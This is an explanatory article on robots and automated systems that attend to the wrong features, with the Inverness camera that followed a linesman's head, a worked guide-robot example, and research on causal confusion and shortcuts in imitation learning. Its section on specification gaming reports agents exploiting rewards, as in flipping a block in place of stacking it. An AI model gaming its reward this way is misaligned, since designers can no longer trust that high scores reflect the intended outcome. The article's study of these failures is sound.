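# Robots and automated systems that attend to the wrong features

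## What it means for a machine to attend to the wrong thing

Robots and other automated systems usually work from signals that stand in for what people want, such as a score, a label or a recorded example of the job. A system can follow such a signal competently and still do the wrong thing, because an irrelevant part of the scene triggers the signal or happened to accompany success during training. Most of the evidence about this failure comes from laboratory robots and simulated agents, but one of the clearest public cases took place at a football ground in the north of Scotland.

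### The camera at Inverness

On 24 October 2020, Inverness Caledonian Thistle drew 1–1 at home with Ayr United in the Scottish Championship. Covid rules kept supporters out of the stadium, so they watched on a live stream. The club had just installed a Pixellot camera system, which was supposed to track the ball and film the match without an operator.

Pixellot's general help page, *How can we help?*, describes several fixed cameras whose pictures a computer joins into one panorama of the pitch. An algorithm continually chooses which part of the panorama to broadcast, panning and zooming digitally by changing the crop. The Broadcast Bridge's *Can Automated Production Replace the Sports Camera?* explains that the algorithm usually tries to find and follow the ball, because in ball sports the action is normally around it. More advanced systems also look for the players.

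At Inverness the algorithm intermittently followed the bald head of a linesman, John McCrossan, according to STV News' *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match* (2020). The Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head* adds that the autumn sun was reflecting off his head, that viewers missed the build-up to Ayr's goal, and that the commentator apologised to them. It is unclear how much else they missed. One supporter complained of seeing the ball for only half the match. Another, quoted in The Next Web's *AI mistakes referee's bald head for football*, said he had missed the goal itself. The league admitted to "a few brief instances of wandering cameras".

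In its first statement, Pixellot acknowledged the problem with the linesman and promised an improvement for the next game. *AI's Confusion Over a Bald Head* (Forziati, 2020) reports the fuller explanation that the company gave to The Verge, a technology site. According to Pixellot, the head looked like the ball, the camera's angle made the head appear to be inside the pitch, and the yellow match ball added to the confusion. Pixellot also said that it had fixed the error shortly after the game, but the company is the only source for that claim.

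The remark about the angle suggests, though Pixellot does not say so, that the software normally discounted ball-like objects beyond the touchline and that this safeguard failed from one viewpoint. The system also used the ball as a proxy for the action, and a ball-like appearance as a proxy for the ball. It mistook McCrossan's head for the ball because it judged by appearance. But even a flawless ball-tracker would have missed a scuffle at the other end of the pitch, because the action is usually, but not always, near the ball.

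### A guide robot in a garden

An invented example makes the parts of the failure easier to name. Suppose a public garden buys a robot to accompany visitors from the gate to the glasshouse at their own pace.

The *true objective* is what the people who build or use a system want it to achieve. In this case, they want the visitor to have company all the way to the glasshouse. No sensor can measure that from second to second, so the engineers use a *proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for it. Suppose the robot earns one point for every second in which a large moving patch of colour fills the middle of its camera image. During trials on a bare path in February, the only such patch is the visitor. In June, a butterfly can produce one too. A butterfly 8 cm across, hovering 40 cm from the lens, takes up as much of the image's width as a person 50 cm across standing 2.5 m away.

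The points are a *reward*, a number that the training procedure assigns after each action. Training adjusts the *policy*, the learned rule that turns the robot's observations into actions such as turning the wheels left, to make the total reward as large as possible. Instead of writing the reward by hand, engineers can train a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour, on data such as visitors' ratings of past tours, and then optimise its scores. A reward model is still a proxy, with the added difficulty that nobody wrote down what it responds to.

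A *feature* is any property of the input that a system can respond to, such as an object's colour, position or motion. People seldom notice features themselves. In *AI's vision problem*, Robbins observes that someone who looks at a coffee mug sees a mug, not straight and curved edges, whereas a vision system graded only on its labels needs no more than patterns that yield the right label. Robbins writes that many such systems would mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because they rely on surface texture.

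Some features have no bearing on the true objective and yet correlate with it in the training data. These are *nuisance features*. If the garden's staff all wore orange jackets when they played the part of visitors, orange is a nuisance feature, and a policy that steers towards orange has learned a *shortcut*: a rule that relies on nuisance features and works only while the correlation holds. A *distractor* is an object or event in the scene that is irrelevant to the task, such as the butterfly, or McCrossan's head. (The roundness of his head was not quite a nuisance feature, since footballs really are round. It was just too little to go on.)

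### Relevant and irrelevant parts of an observation

These definitions fit into a little notation. Write *x* for what the robot observes at one moment, and split it into *u*, the part that bears on the true objective, and *v*, everything else, so that *x* = (*u*, *v*). In the garden, *u* holds the visitor's position and the course of the path, while *v* holds the flowers, the butterflies and the colour of the visitor's coat. A policy π behaves as its builders want only if

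π(*u*, *v*) = π(*u*, *v*′) for every *v* and *v*′,

which means that exchanging one irrelevant background for another leaves the action alone. The failure is a case where the action changes with *v* and the change costs something on the true objective. The second condition matters. A robot that passes a bench on the left instead of the right because of a tulip has responded to *v*, and no one is the worse for it.

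Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, work out a formal version of almost the same scene. Their agent walks beside a pond in a park and sees the world through a camera. Its position on the path matters; the ducks, the ripples and the swaying trees do not. They split the hidden state of the world into *s*, which the agent's actions can influence, and ξ, which evolves on its own, and assume that the two move separately:

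T(*s*′, ξ′ | *s*, ξ, *a*) = T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · T(ξ′ | ξ).

Here *a* is the agent's action and a prime marks the next moment, so the ducks' next positions depend on their present ones and not on where the agent steps. The paper proves that a set of policies that ignore ξ is enough to explore the whole space. With 100 positions on the path and 1,000 arrangements of ducks, there are 100,000 combined states, but the agent needs to tell apart only the 100 positions. The paper also shows that several earlier learning methods fail in this setting, one of them because it builds a separate internal state for each arrangement of ducks.

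Something can be relevant even if the agent can't influence it, though. A visitor walks where she pleases, but the task is about her. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for learning control from video with visual distractors, uses a similar split but treats other vehicles as relevant in autonomous driving, although the car being driven doesn't steer them. The border between *u* and *v* therefore depends on the task, and the same visitor would be a distractor for a robot that counts butterflies.

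*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a nuisance as a variable that affects the data but carries no information about the task. Under this strict definition, a learner would have no reason to rely on *v*, because using it would never have helped in training. Orange jackets do carry information about the task, so a looser definition fits them better. *VJEPA* (2026) uses one for models that predict a learned representation of a future observation rather than the observation itself. There, a nuisance adds no information about the target *once the relevant signal is known*. The orange is no help to a learner that already knows where the visitor is, but it helps a great deal if the learner has not yet worked out how to recognise a visitor, and this is how shortcuts begin.

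A good system may still have to use *v* to recover *u*, because a camera's pixels mix the two. For example, it may need to correct for glare before looking for a person. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) argues more generally that a model that is not allowed to depend on the nuisance is often worse than one that uses the nuisance to extract more from the rest of the input. The equation above allows this because it constrains only the action for a given *u*, not how the system recovers *u*.

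Distractors also differ in how hard they are to screen out. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) builds several kinds into simulated environments for training agents. Background processes such as vibration have distinctive statistics, so a filter can remove them. Mimicking distractors match the statistics of a genuine sensor channel, so no method based only on those statistics can tell them apart. The Pixellot software had a comparable problem with a sunlit scalp. Other distractors rise over the course of a trial, as reward does, but have no causal link to anything the agent does. Lengthening shadows would be an example if the guide robot always trained in the afternoon, because they would grow as the tour neared its successful end.

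### Attention and attention weights

In psychology, to attend to something is to select it when there is too much information to process at once. The *Survey on the attention based RNN model and its applications* (2016) says that people concentrate on part of the information that reaches them and ignore the rest, and describes how computer scientists borrowed the idea. In many neural networks, the word now refers to *attention weights*, numbers that set how much one part of the input contributes to the processing of another. *Understanding Attention* (Sawant and Singh, 2020) reviews the term across several fields and concludes that many of the ideas behind it barely overlap, apart from a common theme of adaptive control of limited resources. The *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) finds nothing in self-attention, where the parts of a single input weight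 one another, that corresponds to top-down selection, which is guided by a purpose.

Large attention weights on the butterfly do not prove that the robot is following it, and the evidence for reading weights this way is mixed. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) starts from conflicting results on whether artificial attention resembles human attention, including a finding that the two do not coincide when people and networks answer questions about images. Even a perfect match with human gaze would not show what controls the robot's wheels, because a network can pass information along at one stage and discard it at the next. In the everyday sense, a machine attends to the butterfly if moving or removing the butterfly would change what the machine does, which an experimenter can check.

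### Specification gaming

Much of the literature on badly chosen objectives concerns *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without the outcome its designers intended. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected total proxy reward can never lower the expected total true reward. The guide robot's score for moving colour fails this test, since every extra second with the butterfly raises the score and leaves the visitor further behind. Some agents exploit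 a loose environment more than a bad reward, as when a simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats flawed rewards and loose environments as overlapping categories with a fuzzy boundary.

A robot that chases butterflies because its reward function gives it points for them is gaming its specification. But a robot with a good reward function might also chase butterflies because it learned the wrong cue, even though it loses points for each one. The two robots look alike from the outside. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), demonstrates both cases by changing one line of a small simulated world so that falling into a pit earns a positive reward. With a reward of 20, ending in the nearest pit was the best available policy, and the learner found it in all ten runs. With a reward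 of 5, below the threshold of about 7.8 at which the pit became worthwhile, an under-trained learner still headed for it. Its authors first mistook this for reward hacking.

Diagnosing this kind of failure takes more than a video of the behaviour. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the label applies only relative to a training process, so one has to know which reward the system was trained on and whether the bad behaviour scored well under it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a much broader analysis of AI risk, likewise recommends that investigators trace a failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or their interaction before they blame the objective.

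The available evidence suggests that the Inverness camera's failure was not a case of gaming. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 80* lists a video feed and pre-tagged match imagery as the system's inputs and files the case under "Robustness", not "Specification". That classification seems right, although the record links to only two press reports, and outsiders never saw how Pixellot trained the software.

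The training signal itself can be at fault, as in one case from text generation rather than robotics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their answers with goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality happened to favour creature words, a nuisance feature. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also appeared outside the Nerdy setting, where that reward had never applied, so a bad signal and a learner's overgeneralisation can both contribute to one failure.

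### Where the wrong feature enters

The guide robot could end up in the flowerbed for several reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies. Researchers have named two of them. In *causal confusion*, a learner mistakes a correlate of the right action or reward for its cause, which is a particular danger when a robot copies demonstrations. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

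| Where the wrong feature enters | What happens to the guide robot |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | In every recorded tour the path ran beside tulips, so the robot steers by tulips and leaves the path where they do. |
| Instructions | A visitor asks for the roses, and the robot drives to the tulips, its usual destination in training. |
| People's judgements | Visitors give higher ratings to tours with butterflies, and the reward model learns to score butterflies. |
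| A vision model's scores | A model that scores images for "robot beside a visitor" gives high marks to a scarecrow in a coat. |
| Novelty | The robot earns reward for sights it cannot predict, and a butterfly's flight never becomes predictable. |
| A goal learned under a correct reward | The reward pays only for staying with the visitor, but every training visitor wore orange, and the robot now follows an orange butterfly. |

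## How copying demonstrations teaches a robot the wrong cue

Engineers can train a robot without writing any reward by recording someone doing the job and having the robot copy them. A gardener might steer the guide robot by remote control through a few hundred tours while it stores its camera images and her commands. A learning program then fits a policy that predicts the command from the image. This is *behavioural cloning*, the simplest kind of *imitation learning*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces it to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, part of its appeal is that demonstrations convey things that are hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

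Write *X*ₜ for the observation at moment *t* and *A*ₜ for the demonstrator's action. Behavioural cloning looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimising

−Σ log π(*A*ₜ | *X*ₜ).

This formula does not include the visitor. The gardener's command is a proxy for the true objective, and any rule that reproduces the command scores equally well, whichever features it relies on. Engineers usually hold out some demonstrations and check the policy's predictions on them. But *Physical AI* warns that a low error on these demonstrations does not guarantee success once the robot acts for itself, because success also depends on whether the demonstrations covered the situations the robot will meet.

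### A visitor and a flower

A small calculation shows how perfect accuracy may not determine which cue the robot learns to use. Let *x* now be the visitor's bearing, in degrees to the right of straight ahead. The gardener always turns the robot by exactly *x*. In every recorded tour, a flower stands beside the visitor, so the robot receives a second input, *y* = *s*·*x*, where *s* is the strength of the flower's signal. A pale daisy might have an *s* of one third, and a bank of red tulips an *s* of 3.

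Suppose the policy turns the robot by *a*·*x* + *b*·*y*, and training has to choose the weights *a* and *b*. Because *y* equals *s*·*x* in every recording, the turn comes to (*a* + *s*·*b*)·*x*, which is correct whenever

*a* + *s*·*b* = 1.

With the tulips, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives a robot that follows the visitor, while *a* = 0 and *b* = 1/3 gives one that follows the tulips and ignores the visitor. Both settings, and the infinitely many mixtures between them, produce no errors on the recorded tours. Holding back some tours for checking doesn't help, and neither does recording another thousand of the same kind, because the tulips are beside the visitor in those too.

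The training procedure breaks the tie. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. On one demonstration the squared error is (*a* + *s*·*b* − 1)²·*x*², and its slope with respect to *b* is always *s* times its slope with respect to *a*. If both weights start at zero, *b* therefore stays equal to *s*·*a* throughout training. Putting this into the condition above gives the point where training stops:

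*a* = 1/(1 + *s*²) and *b* = *s*/(1 + *s*²).

Of all the pairs of weights that fit the data, this one has the smallest *a*² + *b*². The flower contributes *b*·*y* to the turn, which is *s*²/(1 + *s*²) of the whole. The stronger signal gets the larger share because it can produce the right turn with a smaller weight.

This becomes visible only when somebody moves the flower. If the visitor is at bearing *x* and the flower at bearing *f*, the robot turns by (*x* + *s*²·*f*)/(1 + *s*²), a weighted average of the two bearings. The last column of the table gives the result when the visitor is 10° to the right and the flower 30° to the left.

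| Flower's signal *s* | *a* | *b* | Flower's share of the steering | Turn after the flower moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | one tenth | 6° right |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | half | 10° left |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | nine tenths | 26° left |

Demonstrations with the flower somewhere else remove the ambiguity. One tour in which *f* differs from *x* adds the requirement *a*·*x* + *b*·*s*·*f* = *x*. Subtracting the old requirement leaves *b*·*s*·(*f* − *x*) = 0, so *b* must be 0 and *a* must be 1.

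In practice one such tour may not be enough, because gradient descent weights errors by how often they occur. At *s* = 1, if one tour in a hundred has the flower at a random bearing, training corrects the split between visitor and flower about 200 times more slowly than it fits the ordinary tours. An engineer who stops when the average error looks small would probably ship a robot that still steers partly by flowers.

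### How extra information can make a policy worse

The flower became a cue by accident, because of where the gardener recorded the tours. In tasks that unfold over time, the demonstrator's own actions can also create misleading cues. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary self-driving cars that learn from the same human driver. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first car has learned to brake only when the light is on.

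In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes once, for 20 frames in a row, and the light in each frame shows what the driver did in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" matches the driver in 99.8% of frames, failing only at the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. But a car that follows this rule on the road never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

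The car treats an effect of braking as its cause, an error de Haan and colleagues call causal confusion or *causal misidentification*. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells the example with an explicit common cause. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which switches on the light, so the light accompanies the braking that follows.

Image classifiers often perform well despite such errors, because their test images tend to come from the same source as their training images, so the accidental correlations persist. A policy, however, influences what it observes next. Once the car drives itself, the link between hazards and the light disappears, because it depended on the human driver braking. Researchers call this change *distributional shift*, meaning that the learned policy encounters different situations from those the demonstrator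 encountered.

Giving a robot more information can make it perform worse, because each added input is another cue its policy might wrongly rely on. The policy is especially likely to rely on inputs that reveal the past. People tend to continue what they are doing, so the previous action is an excellent predictor of the next one.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues took five standard control problems and added the demonstrator's previous action to the input. The problems were MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small white number in a corner of the screen. The demonstrators were programs that had already learned the tasks by trial and reward. For each problem, the researchers trained identical networks on the same demonstrations,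 with and without the previous action.

All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the policies without the extra number approached the demonstrator's performance, while the others needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted the demonstrator's actions better than the policy without it, but played worse.

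The nuisance feature in these experiments was added deliberately. For a more natural case, the paper cites driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared a policy that received the car's recent positions with one that did not. The policy that received them had lower error on held-out demonstrations (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989), but it had a lower distance score (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

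De Haan and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings, which seems a little generous. The collision counts varied so widely that the two ranges overlap (6.49 ± 5.72 and 3.38 ± 2.55), and nobody checked whether the policy with the history was copying its past actions. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, and other teams had also seen driving policies do worse with histories. But a controlled comparison that removed only the traces of past actions would have been more convincing.

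### Finding the causes by intervening

A common statistical test can fail to identify which features in the recordings cause the demonstrator's actions. The test is whether a feature still carries information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, where they knew the true causes. Taken alone, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance feature carried 0.654 bits. After accounting for the previous observation and action, the three figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so by this test none of the features causes the action.

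The test fails because the car's position and speed follow from the previous moment by fixed rules. Once the past is known, the present state adds no information, even though the demonstrator was responding to it. Such rules are common in robotics, so the difficulty also arises outside toy problems.

The alternative is an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. If somebody switches the brake light on by hand, the human driver does not brake in response, which shows that the light was never her reason for braking. The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that a policy can predict the demonstrator's responses to every such intervention only if it has identified the right causes.

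Its method has two stages. The first trains a single network to imitate the demonstrator using every possible subset of features. At each training step, the program picks a random subset, blanks out the other features, and indicates to the network which ones remain. The network is in effect a family of policies, one for each subset. For the guide robot, one policy would steer by the visitor alone, another by the flower alone, and a third by both.

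The second stage finds out which member works, and it can do so in two ways:

- *Running the policies.* The program picks a subset, lets the corresponding policy attempt the task, and records the total reward. With 30 features there are more than a billion subsets, so it doesn't try them all. It assumes that each feature raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount and estimates those amounts from the attempts so far.
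- *Asking the demonstrator.* The program collects situations in which the policies disagree most, asks the demonstrator what to do there, and favours the subsets that predict the answers.

Running the policies worked well on MountainCar and Hopper. After tens of attempts the program had picked out the true causes and closed most of the gap that the added information had opened. On Hopper, a rival method called GAIL, which practises in the environment until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well. (GAIL performed about equally with and without the nuisance feature, which makes sense for a learner that experiences the consequences of its own actions.)

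Asking the demonstrator also helped on these two problems, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method that queries a demonstrator. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. But asking was ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect proxy for doing well.

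The version that runs the policies requires a measure of success, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary, and some of the policies it tries will be bad. Both versions also need the input split into separate features, so that the program can blank out the flower without altering the visitor. Camera images aren't split this way, so for the Atari games the researchers first trained another network to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping that each would describe one thing. This compression alone lowered performance somewhat. When they deliberately scrambled MountainCar's features together, the score after asking the demonstrator fell from −140 to −165.

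Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need neither the questions nor the measure of success. They rely on choosing how each demonstration starts, which experimenters can usually do anyway. A randomly chosen start has none of the shared history that correlates almost everything with everything else later in a run.

In the garden, the staff would begin each tour with the visitor and the flower in independently chosen places. For each feature of the image, the program then checks which facts about the starting scene the feature depends on, and whether any of those facts also affect what the demonstrator does over the next few moments. The flower's appearance in the image depends on where the staff put the flower, but the gardener's steering doesn't, so the program masks the flower. It keeps the visitor because the visitor's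 starting place affects both the image and the steering.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with enough demonstrations, and under their assumptions, this procedure never masks a feature the demonstrator uses, though it may leave some unused features unmasked. They tested it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. In both, a coloured signal in the corner of the image revealed the previous action. The masked policies did much better than plain behavioural cloning. On the pole task they came close to a policy for which the researchers had covered the signal by hand. On the arm task they fell further short of that policy, probably because the program hadn't separated the features cleanly. The method also needs a record of the underlying scene, such as the measured positions of the visitor and the flower, which somebody has to supply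 outside a simulator.

### The Pong policy that relied on the scoreboard

In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in Pong without planting a number on the screen. They trained one policy by behavioural cloning on ordinary images of the game and another on images with the score blanked out. The first played poorly when they hid the score, while the second played well whether or not the score was visible. The score doesn't affect where the paddle should go, so the first policy had evidently been using it to predict the demonstrator's moves. One plausible reason is that each score appears only during a short stretch of a recorded game, so it helps identify which moves came next.

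One remedy, OREO, hides whole objects at random during training. A separate network first learns to assign each patch of the image one of 512 codes, and patches that show similar things tend to get the same code. The carrots in the game Gopher, for example, all have the same code or similar ones. While the policy trains, the program switches off each code with a probability of one half, so that everything with that code disappears together. A policy that relied only on the scoreboard would then fail about half the time. Ordinary dropout, an older technique, switches off individual units of the network, which usually leaves enough information about the scoreboard for the policy to use.

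Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, behavioural cloning averaged 73.2%, the best rival masking method 91.7%, and OREO 105.6%. A few games with very high scores pull these averages up, and the medians are closer together (44.1% for cloning and 51.2% for OREO). On the unmodified games, cloning averaged 82.0% and OREO 114.9%, which suggests that the original demonstrations already contained misleading cues. But in the unmodified DemonAttack, OREO scored 0 points and cloning scored 239.

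The same paper includes a test in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 150 demonstrations. OREO raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn. On full routes with moving obstacles, it raised the rate from 18% to 30%, so the policy still failed on most of them.

In Park and colleagues' reimplementation, the method of de Haan and colleagues averaged 71.7% on the modified games without practice, slightly below plain cloning. Practice improved it somewhat, but OREO remained ahead in most of the games compared. Park and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the difficulty of splitting a complicated image into separate features. They also tried a method that discards whatever doesn't help to predict the demonstrator's action. It did worse than OREO in most of the games tested, which makes sense because nuisance features of this kind help to predict the action, so the method doesn't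 discard them.

OREO doesn't identify causes, however. It only pushes the policy to spread its reliance over everything in view, and Pfrommer and colleagues object that this weakens the influence of a nuisance feature without eliminating it. The garden example bears them out. Suppose training hides the visitor half the time and the flower half the time, independently, and doubles whatever remains visible to compensate, as OREO does. Write *A* for the visitor's contribution to the turn (*a*) and *B* for the flower's (*s*·*b*). The average error is then proportional to

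(*A* + *B* − 1)² + *A*² + *B*²,

which is smallest when *A* and *B* are both one third. The flower ends up with half of the steering, whatever the strength of its signal. For the tulips that is an improvement, from nine tenths to a half. For the daisy it is a deterioration, from one tenth to a half. (The robot also turns only two thirds as far as it should. A deep network has more freedom than two weights, so the exact shares need not carry over.) Hiding objects at random is a sensible precaution when a conspicuous nuisance dominates the scene, but it can't replace evidence about which object matters.

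### Why large robot datasets encourage shortcuts

The experiments so far involve small, mostly simulated problems. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that the difficulty will fade once robots learn from enough varied data. It studies *generalist* policies, which learn many tasks from pooled recordings. Many of these are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The largest open pool, Open X-Embodiment, combines more than a million recorded episodes from many separate collections.

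In one test, three policies trained on this pool were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can. The training data includes both tasks, but in different collections, and only one of those contains the can. Something about the simulated scene apparently matched that collection and influenced the policies more than the instruction did.

The paper uses the same division into relevant factors *u* and irrelevant factors *v* as the garden example. Here *u* includes the object's position and the instruction, and *v* includes the background and the camera's viewpoint. A policy can learn to use *v* when the two are not independent in the training data, that is, when

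*p*(*u*, *v*) ≠ *p*(*u*)·*p*(*v*).

The flower beside the visitor is an extreme case, since there *v* determines *u* exactly.

Xing and colleagues argue that pooling creates such dependence even if each collection is faultless by itself. For example, one garden might record its tours with a low camera and have visitors who keep left, while another uses a high camera and has visitors who keep right. Camera height doesn't help predict where visitors will be within either garden, but in the pooled data a robot can use it to tell which garden it is in, and therefore on which side to expect somebody.

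To measure the dependence, they use the mutual information *I*(*u*, *v*), the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other, and divide it by the average entropy of the two, where entropy *H* measures in bits how much a factor varies:

*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 2·*I*(*u*, *v*) / (*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)).

For two equally large collections that have no values of *u* or *v* in common, the result is

*Ī* = 4/(*C* + 4),

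where *C* adds up the entropies of *u* and *v* inside each collection. If each garden has a single visitor position and a single camera angle, *C* is 0 and the dependence is complete. With two equally likely positions and two angles in each garden, *C* is 4 and *Ī* falls to one half. With eight of each, *C* is 12 and *Ī* is one quarter. Variety within each collection therefore weakens the correlation relative to everything else there is to learn. It does not remove it. The mutual information itself stays at exactly one bit, because the camera angle still gives away which garden it is.

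Overlap between the collections should help more, since a camera angle that occurs in both gardens identifies neither. The paper's second result, which can't be right in general as stated, puts an upper limit on *Ī* that shrinks as the shared values become more common and reaches zero when the collections share all their values. Suppose visitors keep left in 90% of the first garden's tours and 10% of the second's, and that the camera is low in 90% and 10% of them, independently within each garden. Every combination occurs in both gardens, so the limit is zero. But in the pooled data, a low camera and a visitor on the left coincide in 41% of tours, rather than the 25% expected under independence, and *Ī* is 0.32. The collections have to share their values in similar proportions.

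An experiment with a real robot showed that the proportions matter. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but each occurred more often with one background colour than with the other. The researchers then tested the policy against a white background, which had mostly appeared with horizontal pulls, while varying the other books.

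One diagnostic method, which learned to distinguish failed attempts from successful ones, identified the stacked book as the cause of the failures. The book was present when the robot failed but did not cause the failures. A second method, Cupid, traced them to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers used this result to rebalance the training data, the policy succeeded in 84% of attempts.

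Xing and colleagues examined 27 collections from Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot demonstrations, and found that the images and instructions within each vary far less than those in common image datasets. Even DROID, a recent collection designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less varied. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appear in more than one collection. Misleading links between background and task can also arise within a collection, as they do in some of these. In one from Berkeley, people moving about changed the background over time while the tasks also changed, so background and task became linked.

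The paper also offers a hypothesis about which factor the policy will rely on. In a linear model, moving two collections further apart in some feature proportionally increases that feature's initial influence on the weights. The flower's *s* has the same effect. The collections in Open X-Embodiment look very different but have fairly similar instructions, which would explain why policies trained on it rely more on visual features than on instructions. The argument covers only the start of training in a linear model, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

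### Tests of better data

The experimental evidence doesn't depend on the faulty bound. Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a simulated robot arm, to create pairs of demonstration collections, each with its own camera viewpoints and starting positions for a bowl. They trained three kinds of policy on these pairs, then tested them with the combinations swapped, so that the first collection's bowl positions were seen from the second collection's viewpoints. Human judges also watched videos of the attempts and scored each one from 0 (no sign of the shortcut) to 1 (the robot clearly performed the wrong task for that viewpoint).

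When each set of demonstrations covered few viewpoints and the two sets lay far apart, the policies relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded. Widening the range of viewpoints or moving the two sets closer together let all three policies succeed sometimes. One of the three was π0, a strong VLA whose earlier training on large robot datasets had not made it immune to the shortcut. The robots stopped following the shortcut to the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. Because the researchers chose viewpoint settings around this transition, the experiments show that it exists but not how common it is in ordinary datasets.

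There were two exceptions. More varied bowl positions did not help the one policy that received no written instruction, probably because it had no other way to tell which feature mattered. More viewpoints made things worse when each task got its own viewpoint, because the viewpoint then identified the task. Going from two viewpoints to ten in this way reduced the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, to zero. Likewise, recording each of the guide robot's routes in a different season would add variety but also teach the robot to choose routes by the weather.

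The team repeated the basic test with a real arm and two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of placing a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of placing a snack bag, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. After training on these, π0 often fetched the wrong bag when the instruction came with the other camera. The researchers then tried two remedies, with ten trials per condition:

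| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score (0 is best) | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The first remedy is more surprising, because the new demonstrations never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. They showed only that the camera's position doesn't determine the task, and the policy applied this to the old objects too. The experiment did not test an equal amount of extra data from a single camera, so some of the improvement in success rate may come from having more data, but that alone would hardly explain why the shortcut vanished.

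When new recordings are impractical, engineers can supply other evidence of what matters, such as the demonstrator's gaze or markers on the relevant objects, or alter existing recordings. The artificial images in the table came from a model that redraws a scene from another angle. In another experiment, the researchers swapped objects between scenes by cutting and pasting parts of the images. The original data had paired a banana with a yellow tablecloth and the left camera, and a watermelon with a bare table and the right camera. A policy trained on these pairs had a shortcut score of 0.8 on the real arm. Swapping the fruit lowered that score, and an equivalent swap lowered the score in simulation, where the policy had ignored the instructions entirely. This experiment measured whether the robot went for the right object, not whether it completed the task.

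Xing and colleagues have not applied these alterations to all of Open X-Embodiment, where the computation required and the flaws in the artificial images could both be serious problems. They also do not identify which shortcuts the policies trained on that dataset have learned. *What Matters, When?* (2026) still describes imitation policies for robots as vulnerable to accidental correlations between what they observe and what they do, and cites evidence that ACT, an imitation method, can rely on irrelevant objects in the scene.

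For new data, Xing and colleagues advise holding some factors fixed and varying the rest independently of one another, instead of collecting whatever varied data is easiest to get. They point out that the developers of two leading systems, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and built their own controlled datasets. This fits the theory, but those systems differ from their predecessors in many other ways, so the small experiments with the bags and the bowl are still better evidence for it.

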